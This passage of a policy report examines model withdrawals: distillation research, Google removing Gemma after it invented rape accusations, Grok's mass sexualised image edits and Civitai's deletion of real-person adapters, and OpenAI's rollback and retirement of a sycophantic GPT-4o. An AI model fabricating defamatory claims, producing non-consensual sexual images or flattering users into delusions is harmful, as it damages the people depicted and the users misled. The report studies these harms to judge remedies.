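| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

General imitation made the models less accurate. It also did not improve their scores on tests of academic knowledge or programming, no matter how much imitation data the researchers added. Starting from a larger LLaMA did improve those scores. Training on questions like those in the test worked much better than general imitation and brought the larger model close to ChatGPT.

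General imitation did copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT itself on a second attempt. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without the expertise or time to check the answers had mistaken confidence for accuracy. Their finding also casts doubt on Alpaca's 90–89 result, which measured five people's preferences rather than factual accuracy.

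For someone who wants facts, an imitation model is a worse substitute for ChatGPT than it looks. The two broadly trained LLaMA models gave the expected answer 10% and 15% of the time, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. If harm is proportional to the number of wrong answers, *q* is about 1.3 for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. This estimate is rough because the test counts only exact matches, and some "wrong" answers may be harmless or even right.

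Models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned to decline objectionable requests as it does, and their output became less toxic as training went on. A distilled model can therefore start out with some of the original's safeguards, though whoever holds it can train them away.

### Later work on distillation

*The False Promise* tested simple methods on weak base models and acknowledged that better techniques might do more, which they did by 2025. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained much smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Some of the small models beat R1 on certain reasoning tasks.

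Facts have been harder to transfer through distillation. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that standard distillation late in a model's main training improved reasoning but worsened factual recall, while a modified method improved both.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skills from knowledge more cleanly by inventing facts that could not have been in any model's training data. They made 25 tables of random digits, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits. The tables follow no rule, so a model can only memorise them. The student model learned 20 tables and how to look up one result after another in a chain. One teacher had also learned the other five tables. Another had learned only the first 20 but could solve branching problems, in which a model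 must hold one result while it works out a second and then combine them.

Across four base models, students of the teacher with the extra skill solved an average of 79% of branching problems whose structure they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with the extra facts answered only 13% of single-fact questions about the new tables and 0.5% of questions that required several of those facts in sequence.

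Part of the cause is the quantity that the training minimises. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The usual version minimises the reverse divergence, Σ *S* log(*S*/*T*), summed over possible tokens, where *S* is the student's probability and *T* is the teacher's. Each term is weighted by *S*, so a correct answer to which the student gives almost no probability hardly affects the total. The forward divergence, Σ *T* log(*T*/*S*), is weighted by *T* and heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that have high probability under the teacher. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, much of the factual transfer returned. On ordinary tests, the reverse version raised mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

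A hosted service typically withholds these probabilities. Alpaca's recipe doesn't need them, because training on a teacher's sampled text approximates the forward version. This training can teach only the facts its examples cover, which is consistent with the success of the 6,000 targeted questions. Someone who copies a model through hosted access can therefore get a narrow ability cheaply and, with better methods than Alpaca's, considerable reasoning skill. Copying everything the teacher knows would take far more examples.

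Caution and carelessness can also transfer from a teacher model to its student. *Imprinting* (2026) studies teachers with contrasting attitudes to safety and finds that their students' behaviour shifts after training on ordinary, correct answers, even when student and teacher come from different model families. The *q* of a distilled substitute therefore depends on which model its maker copied and how well they copied it.

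### Google removes Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, some small enough to run on a phone. Until the end of October 2025, people could also chat with it in AI Studio, a Google website for trying out models. Users had to declare that they were developers, but non-developers gained access too. VentureBeat notes that AI Studio was easier for beginners than Google's professional platform.

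On 29 October, at a Senate hearing about government pressure on technology companies, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had generated false child rape allegations against the activist Robby Starbuck. A Google vice-president replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a second case. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had produced a false accusation and dated it to a 1987 election campaign, eleven years before she ran for the state senate. The news links it supplied led to error pages or unrelated articles. Blackburn demanded an explanation and told Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

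Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within about two days. In a post on X, the company said that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool, that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, and that it was ending access on AI Studio "to prevent this confusion". Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and the weights remained available.

Blackburn (2025) wrote again on 19 November, after Google had replied. By her account, the company called such errors inherent to all large language models and considered removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficient. She answered that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that developers had built it into hundreds of applications, which the removal did not affect. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main consumer chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as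 proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem.

She is right about the surviving copies, but this also counts against her own remedy, because even a complete shutdown by Google would not have stopped an application that runs its own copy. The Gemini comparison is weaker evidence than she suggests. It rests on one question, which Google might have handled specially by then, and Gemma lacked the search tools that help Gemini check facts, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*. The comparison still suggests that a company can reduce the harm by offering the public a different system.

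VentureBeat accepted that companies should remove models that produce harmful output, but warned that developers can lose their work when a hosted model is withdrawn. Google did not tell the publication whether existing AI Studio projects that used Gemma would be preserved. VentureBeat was also concerned that lawmakers could use experimental models as leverage.

Only people who used Gemma through a web page lost access, including some developers who used the page for quick tests. Programmers could switch to the programming interface (API) with a few lines of code, and anyone comfortable installing software could run a small version at home. Few casual users would do either to keep using Gemma, since better chatbots were free.

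### Whether ending casual use is enough

Determined users matter much less here than for weapons or hacking, because a person who wants to smear a senator can write the lie without any model. The harm Blackburn described arises when someone asks in good faith, gets a confident answer with what look like sources, and believes it or passes it on. This can hurt both the person who is misled and the person whose reputation is damaged, and neither wants to keep Gemma available.

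Casual users who lose such a tool also have no reason to look for a copy and are more likely to ask another chatbot. If that chatbot invents accusations less often, *q* is below 1 and the withdrawal reduces harm even if users take every question there. By this reasoning, Google's removal probably did some good among the people it affected, though no one has published figures on what they used instead.

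The difficulty is how few people it may have affected. The formula *s* × *q* describes only users who lost access, and many people use Gemma elsewhere. Let *a* be the share of casual questions to Gemma that went through AI Studio. The harm that remains, as a share of the original, is then

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *s* × *q*

With an illustrative value of 0.1 for *a*, 90% of the harm would remain even if nobody who lost access used another chatbot. The true value is unknown, but AI Studio was a site for developers, and Blackburn counted hundreds of applications outside it.

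Friction gives little protection in those applications, because only the developer needs the skill to run Gemma. Customers can simply type questions into the finished product, and may not know which model is answering. Alpaca was different, because in its first week nearly all casual visitors probably used it through the Stanford demo. With *a* close to 1, closing the demo nearly ended this particular harm, even though anyone with the skill could rebuild the model.

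Ending casual use of Gemma on Google's own site was a sensible first step, but it fell well short of a remedy. A corrected model could reach more of the remaining users, but only if application developers install it. Tse and colleagues stress that such updates depend on voluntary adoption, and Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warn that malicious users of open models have a reason to refuse a fix and nobody can make them adopt it. Most developers, however, have good reason to install a fix for false accusations. The owner of a homework app, for example, gains nothing from a model that invents crimes, and may fear a lawsuit. The owner could also add a search tool or block questions about named people without waiting for Google.

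Google's restriction on the Gemma family did not last long. On 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), it released a new generation and put the two largest models on AI Studio, the site from which it had removed Gemma five months earlier. Google's *Gemma 4* reports more than 400 million downloads across all generations, and *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4* (Eisinger, 2026) reports 150 million downloads of the new generation by June. Puter, an outside company, offers one of the new models as a browser chat that needs no setup. Google's launch post describes gains in reasoning and coding but gives no figure for how often the models invent claims about real people.

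## Sexual deepfakes: Grok's image editor and the models removed from Civitai

Someone who makes a sexual image of a real person without consent has a reason to look for another tool when one disappears, because they want the image. People who asked Gemma about a senator, by contrast, did not want a false answer. The victim of a sexual deepfake may never have used the tool at all. In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI restricted image editing by its hosted chatbot, Grok, on his social network X. About eight months earlier Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had deleted tens of thousands of downloadable files that depicted particular real people.

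### Grok's image editing on X

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes a new feature that let X users reply to someone's photograph with a request to alter it. Grok's account would then post the altered version publicly in the same conversation. Requests to undress people grew through December 2025 and surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

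Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample from the whole period. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics collected images without filtering them by content. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of output, according to Futurism, and TechSpot gives her overall percentage.

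| Who counted | Images examined | Dates | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | One day's output | Early January | Sexualised images | 85% |

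Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their definitions. CCDH counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The newspaper counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. Applying the newspaper's share to all the images Grok posted gives 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH's share, based on 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, gives 3.0 million sexualised images in eleven days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

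CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. AI Forensics reported that 2% of the images it examined showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes children in ordinary clothes.

None of these definitions accounts for consent. Some images, like Musk's, showed the person who shared them. These were probably a minority, because AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to somebody else. Many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear rather than nude, which affects whether the law covers them.

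Many casual users took part in the wave. About 8,500 accounts requested the 20,000 images in AI Forensics' sample, an average of 2.4 each. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* reports that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse in data from 7 January. Losing the tool could therefore stop many casual users while leaving a smaller group with a strong motive to replace it.

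### What each restriction changed

X made its first change on 8–9 January, when it limited Grok's image generation and editing on the platform to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly but give no figure. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified accounts made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those accounts kept making images at the same rate, total output fell by about 78%. Subscribers could still request the same things, however, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for non-paying users.

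Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. National blocks gave governments bargaining power, as Italy's block of ChatGPT had. Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced further limits, according to Reuters. The counts above cover X as a whole, so they cannot show how far use fell in any of these countries.

Those further limits came on 14–15 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok's X account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, for any user in any country, while a ban on generating such pictures from scratch applied only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

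AI Forensics provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. People in minimal attire appeared in about half the sampled images around the turn of the year and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. The drop came before X announced the second set of limits. X may have introduced some safeguards before announcing them, as AI Forensics suspects, or the remaining subscribers may have asked for different things. The effects of the two sets of limits can't be separated using these figures.

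If output fell to 22% of its earlier level and the share of such images fell from 53% to 10%, Grok was posting roughly 4% as many of them as before (0.22 × 0.10 ÷ 0.53). Nobody measured the total directly, and the 22% assumes that subscribers did not change their habits. Still, the number of sexualised images that Grok posted publicly on X almost certainly fell a great deal.

### Other routes to Grok

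The limits applied to Grok's account on X but left its website and app largely unchanged. On 19 January, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, Euronews (2026) reported. Users could reach the tool through Grok's website or Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The results there were far more explicit than on X. This sample can't show what the X account produced after the limits, because it covers a different service and AI Forensics' brief doesn't explain how it chose the conversations.

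It also doesn't show that people moved from X to the website. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on the website in August 2025, and WIRED and AI Forensics had reported explicit material there on 7 January, before X restricted anything. Some of the users AI Forensics observed on 19 January may have been using the website for months.

Grok still generated sexualised images of people without their consent when Reuters reporters tested it after the limits were introduced, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). WIRED found such images of famous women on Grok months later. In the same tests, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused the requests, while Google's Gemini refused one and fulfilled another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.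 A casual user who left Grok for a mainstream rival would therefore often have met better safeguards, though one who opened Grok's website would have met weaker ones. For the move to a rival, *q*, the harmfulness of the use that moved, would have been below 1.

For this second user, *q* has to cover two harms that changed in opposite directions. The website could make a more degrading picture, but it did not automatically publish it under the victim's own post, where her friends, colleagues and strangers would see it. The user had to post it separately, and many would not have bothered or dared. Some of the requests on X were also a public performance, for which a private picture is a poor substitute. The restrictions probably reduced public harassment much more than they reduced the private making of explicit images.

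### Adapters that depict one person

Civitai's files worked differently. An image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, both open-weight, can draw people in general but may not draw a particular person reliably. An adapter is a small add-on file that teaches it to do so. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique with many ordinary uses, such as teaching a model an artist's style. Training leaves the original weights alone and stores only a compressed correction to them:

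*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is one of the model's grids of weights, and *B* and *A* are two much smaller grids whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they hold 96,000 numbers between them, about 1% as many. Adapters therefore take little computing power to make and are quick to copy, but they are useless without a base model.

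*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 files on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Four-fifths of them were also tagged as LoRA adapters. The files had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Many creators had trained theirs on as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

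When the researchers looked more closely at files based on Stable Diffusion and Flux, they found 2,083 that targeted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Not all of the targets were famous. One person whose file was labeled "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Download counts don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual. Only 14.5% of the celebrity files were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had openly explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that creators hid their purpose, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban files that could make them. Their data support this suspicion but don't prove it. Fourteen of the 100 most downloaded files depicted adult film performers, and some descriptions mentioned nudity.

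Supply was concentrated. A single user had uploaded 975 files, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. The researchers suggested banning prolific creators as well as deleting files, which might slow the creation of replacements.

### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

Payment companies forced Civitai to act. In May 2025 the site lost its card processor, so users could no longer pay by card for the currency they spent on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones, as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment partners. The site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media expected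 the ban to hamper the making of such images, at least temporarily.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files. Users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier that month, when the site first hinted at new rules, and they worked faster after the announcement. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and more than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face under generic names. Someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them, but the archivists ran a separate index.

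404 Media found copies of about a tenth of the files on one host, so at least that share survived. The number of files is also a poor guide to demand. In data from Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most downloaded files made up 0.3% of the collection but almost 10% of its downloads, so archivists who saved the popular files first could have preserved much more than a tenth of what people wanted. Nobody could recall the copies already on users' own computers.

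Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. The outlet found no explicit ban on models of real people in the company's rules, but Hawkins and colleagues had judged that all the models of identifiable people they examined there probably broke its rule against publishing content without the consent of those shown. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that Hugging Face executives had publicly called for an end to this kind of abuse. The company could have stopped hosting the files, so they remained available partly because of weak enforcement and not only because open files can be copied.

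In July, pressure from payment companies also led another host, Tensor.Art, to restrict pornographic models and models of real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). Unlike a single site's moderators, a payment company can influence several sites at once, but it has little influence over a volunteer archive that sells nothing.

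### Comparing the two supplies

| | Grok on X before the restrictions | Person-specific files on Civitai before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free, with daily limits | Public download, plus a suitable computer or paid online generation |
| Ease | A short reply to a post | Some setup and practice on one's own computer |
| Photographs needed | One, often already in the conversation | Around 20 or more to make a file, none to use an existing one |
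| Built-in distribution | Automatic public posting | None for images a user made at home |
| Known scale | 1.8 to 3.0 million sexualised images in nine to eleven days | 14.9 million downloads in about two years |
| Control after release | xAI could change every user's access | Civitai could delete only its own copy |

Grok's output is better compared with images found in circulation than with model downloads, because one downloaded file can produce any number of images or none. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, or about 590 a day, in posts collected over 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan board devoted to requests for sexual content. By the newspaper's conservative count, Grok had produced around 200,000 sexualised images a day, some 340 times as many. The 4chan images were much more explicit on average, and many images never reach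 a public board. Even so, the gap indicates how much free access and automatic posting can add to the number of images.

No one knows how many people Grok's image editor or the Civitai models harmed. The Grok studies counted images, and one woman may appear in hundreds. For adapters, we can estimate a rough upper limit on the number of people depicted. The 864 sexual adapters shared on 4chan depicted 492 celebrities, about 1.8 adapters for each. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller set of 156 that depicted 141 women. At these ratios, Civitai's 34,439 celebrity files would depict about 20,000 or 31,000 people. The true number is probably lower, because a large collection contains more duplicates of the most famous people.

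Adapters and image editors also threaten different people. An adapter needs many photographs of its target, who is therefore usually a celebrity, while an editor needs only one. In the 4chan material from early 2026, 55.8% of items depicted people who were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research and infer a large shift towards private individuals. Part of the difference must be due to the choice of website, since the earlier figure comes from a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. But the newer tools clearly make private individuals easier to target, and deleting celebrity adapters does little to protect a schoolgirl whose classmate has one photograph of her.

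### Whether users moved elsewhere

The evidence on substitution is better for adapters than for Grok, though still weak. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments posted in a 4chan community between June and November 2025. Mentions of models, adapters and related resources rose briefly in July and August, after Civitai's ban, and the researchers suggest that sharing may have moved to the 4chan community. Their data begin on 9 June, over two weeks after the ban, so they include no pre-ban level for comparison.

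Other events that spring could also explain the rise. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or artificial, without consent. A week later MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider. Civitai's announcement followed within three weeks. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that many MrDeepFakes members had come from Reddit after it banned a deepfake community of more than 90,000 subscribers in 2018.

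Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied deepfake activity on three other forums after the vote and the closure. They used a synthetic control, combining trends in other kinds of pornography on each forum to estimate how deepfake activity would have developed without the two events. Deepfake posts and requests rose above that estimate on all three forums, and the increases lasted.

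These results make it unlikely that demand vanished, but they don't establish that total demand stayed level, because the researchers measured sites that could gain users and did not subtract the activity lost when MrDeepFakes closed. On one forum, the rise began before either event. The data also run to September 2025, so Civitai's ban falls inside the period whose changes the researchers attribute to those two events. Closing a website where people exchange images also differs from withdrawing the model that makes them.

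A comment in the 4chan data shows some friction more directly. In July 2025 a user wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that since Civitai's ban people had had to make new adapters privately, and that he could not find ones for two particular women. People with the skill could replace a missing file, but others had to wait or go without. Requests for finished images rarely worked either. The researchers' automated method found a response to only 62 of 17,702 requests, or 0.4%. The method misses some responses, but probably not enough to make such requests a reliable way to get images.

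Some users respond by learning to generate content themselves. Among the community's named users, 71 who had previously taken other roles began posting generated content during the study, and 40 of them had first interacted with people who gave technical help. This suggests that substitution can rise over time as experienced users share what they know, though it doesn't prove that the help caused the change, since keen beginners are more likely to ask questions.

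By early 2026 the archives were well established. Of the sexual models linked from the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, 98.7% came through one public archive, and 63% of the models shared there had disappeared from their original host at least once. These figures don't measure how many deleted files survive, because people share links that work, and files that vanished for good would not appear in the sample. They still show that dedicated users had a dependable way to get deleted models.

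No study follows the same Grok users across the January restrictions. Medeiros and colleagues stopped collecting 4chan data in November 2025, when Grok already accounted for 12.9% of the model mentions in it. Cui and colleagues started collecting on 27 January 2026, after the restrictions, and found that open-weight models dominated, with Stable Diffusion models used for 42.4% of the fully generated images. That could reflect a move away from Grok or a technically skilled community's long-standing preference for open-weight models.

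Most people who made sexual deepfakes with Grok probably did not switch to adapters, because a request on X took seconds and running an image model at home takes equipment and patience. Commercial "nudify" services are a likelier substitute. Like Grok, they need only one photograph, and they can cost as little as six cents an image. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 such apps on Reddit, many posted by users who earned credits for referrals. When one app changed its terms to let it cancel those credits, mentions of it fell sharply, though some users switched to alternatives. These services are easier to disrupt than a file archive because they depend on operators who want money and publicity.

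The Civitai case partly supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that action against models tailored to this abuse was feasible. Civitai, the main public catalogue of these models, removed them, which made them harder to get for people who relied on the site. The benefit was greatest for women depicted by models that nobody had saved. It may have been small for the most popular targets, and it was close to zero for people whom abusers could target with a single photograph.

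### The EU ban on nudification systems

A ban in the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (wording reproduced in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

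The ban can apply to general chatbots as well as apps sold for undressing people. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. In January, AI Forensics found that the EU's Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and app. The new rule closes that gap because it applies to the AI system wherever people use it. It also goes further than the American act, which targets those who publish images and the platforms that host them, but not the suppliers of tools.

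But the ban's wording may not cover much of the sexualised imagery posted on X. A picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show her intimate parts or a sexually explicit activity, yet CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised in its estimate. AI Forensics had warned that definitions built around explicit content overlook this kind of humiliation. The ban fits the nudity on Grok's website better than the public images on X that caused the outcry.

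Enforcement will be easiest against companies with customers, staff or revenue in the EU, such as xAI and many commercial app makers, though an operator abroad can reopen under another name. Enforcement against adapters will be harder because an adapter does nothing by itself, so it is debatable whether someone who uploads one has placed an "AI system" on the market. Because the ban also covers use, it may apply to a person who runs a saved copy to make a prohibited image, but the authorities would rarely know until the image surfaced. The Commission can separately restrict whole models in the EU, but that would not remove saved copies either.

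The Commission's guidelines for the ban may settle some of these questions. A consultation on the draft is open until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For open-weight models, much will depend on which safeguards count as adequate when users can remove them after downloading the model.

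## GPT-4o: withdrawing a model that harmed some of its own users

GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025, put its own users at risk, whereas a sexual deepfake usually hurts someone who never used the tool. The model encouraged some users' delusions, and others became emotionally dependent on it. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege more serious harm. OpenAI had never published GPT-4o's weights, so it could end access far more thoroughly than Civitai or Google could with files that people had already downloaded.

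### The April 2025 rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. Users reported that the updated model supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

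Before the launch, a small group of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. It released the update based on the users' reactions. Their approval turned out to be a poor guide to whether the model was good for them, which also matters for the later protests.

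OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the model had many conversations even in those few days.

OpenAI chose the substitute in this withdrawal by returning everyone who kept using GPT-4o in ChatGPT to the earlier version. *s* was therefore close to 1, and the benefit depended on how far *q* was below 1. People who preferred the flattering version could not keep running it because they had no copy of its weights. The rollback could not undo the beliefs people had already formed or the things they had already done on the model's advice. The restored version was not free of sycophancy either, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing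 that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. Many users were furious. They complained less about performance than about losing a companion, and OpenAI brought the model back the same month, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

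In September OpenAI began switching sensitive or emotional conversations to other models partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Even with access to GPT-4o restored, subscribers who chose it could therefore be switched away from it in the conversations where OpenAI thought it was most dangerous.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention harm. Only subscribers could choose the model, so the share of subscribers who did must have been higher than 0.1%. OpenAI did not give the total number of users behind this figure, but 0.1% of 500 million would be 500,000 people.

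Other routes stayed open for longer.

| Route to GPT-4o | Who could use it | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as the default model | Everyone | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, chosen from a menu | Paying subscribers | 13 February 2026 |
| API, version matching ChatGPT's | Developers | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs (chatbots set up with their own instructions) | Business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
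| API, version of May 2024 | Developers | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | Developers | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the dates for business customers, and its *Deprecations* gives most of the dates for developers. OpenAI did not announce the January 2027 date until October 2026, and it may sell some developers dedicated capacity after January. So developers will have had some version of GPT-4o for at least eleven months after subscribers lost it, and any of them could build it into an app for other people.

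But that app would not contain the model people were protesting about. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and developers could reach the updated model only through chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI shut down four days after it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Wu points out that OpenAI never released an unchanging version of the updated model for developers. The newest version of GPT-4o they can still use dates from November 2024.

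### Why a surviving substitute matters less

Like the people who believed Gemma's false answers, most people at risk from GPT-4o had not gone looking for anything dangerous, so the survival of substitutes matters less here. They opened a popular app for help with an email or a bad week, and the app gave them its default model. As a rough model,

harm = *N* × *h* × *r*

where *N* is the number of users, *h* the average hours each spends with the model, and *r* the harm per hour. A rival that flatters people just as much adds to the harm only if people go there and spend time with it. Few had a reason to, so changing the default for hundreds of millions of people can reduce the total even if every rival stays as it was.

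OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations in which its safeguards needed strengthening. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night may therefore also face more risk per hour than someone who uses it briefly.

Heavy use also makes people attached to a model, which complicates the argument. The people with the most exposure to GPT-4o had the strongest reason to look for it elsewhere or rebuild it. They resemble the determined users described in earlier sections, although they wanted company.

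### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April, these shares come to about 350,000, 750,000 and 750,000 people.

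These figures estimate distress among users and don't show that ChatGPT caused it, since any population of that size includes many people in crisis. The estimates are also sensitive to measurement error, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the conversations are so rare. A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, more than the entire 0.07% estimate. By October the default model was GPT-5, so the figures describe ChatGPT as a whole rather than GPT-4o in particular.

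OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare GPT-4o's answers in difficult conversations with those of its updated GPT-5. If harm is proportional to the number of undesired answers, which is a large assumption, the results give a rough estimate of *q* for people who moved from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5.

| Kind of conversation | Answers reviewed | Reduction in undesired answers | Implied *q* |
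|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 0.61 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 0.48 |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 0.58 |

OpenAI graded its own product against its own rules, using conversations it had chosen because they were difficult. The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The comparison measures the models' responses, not their effects on users. Still, all three rows show improvement, and OpenAI also reports improvements in real traffic.

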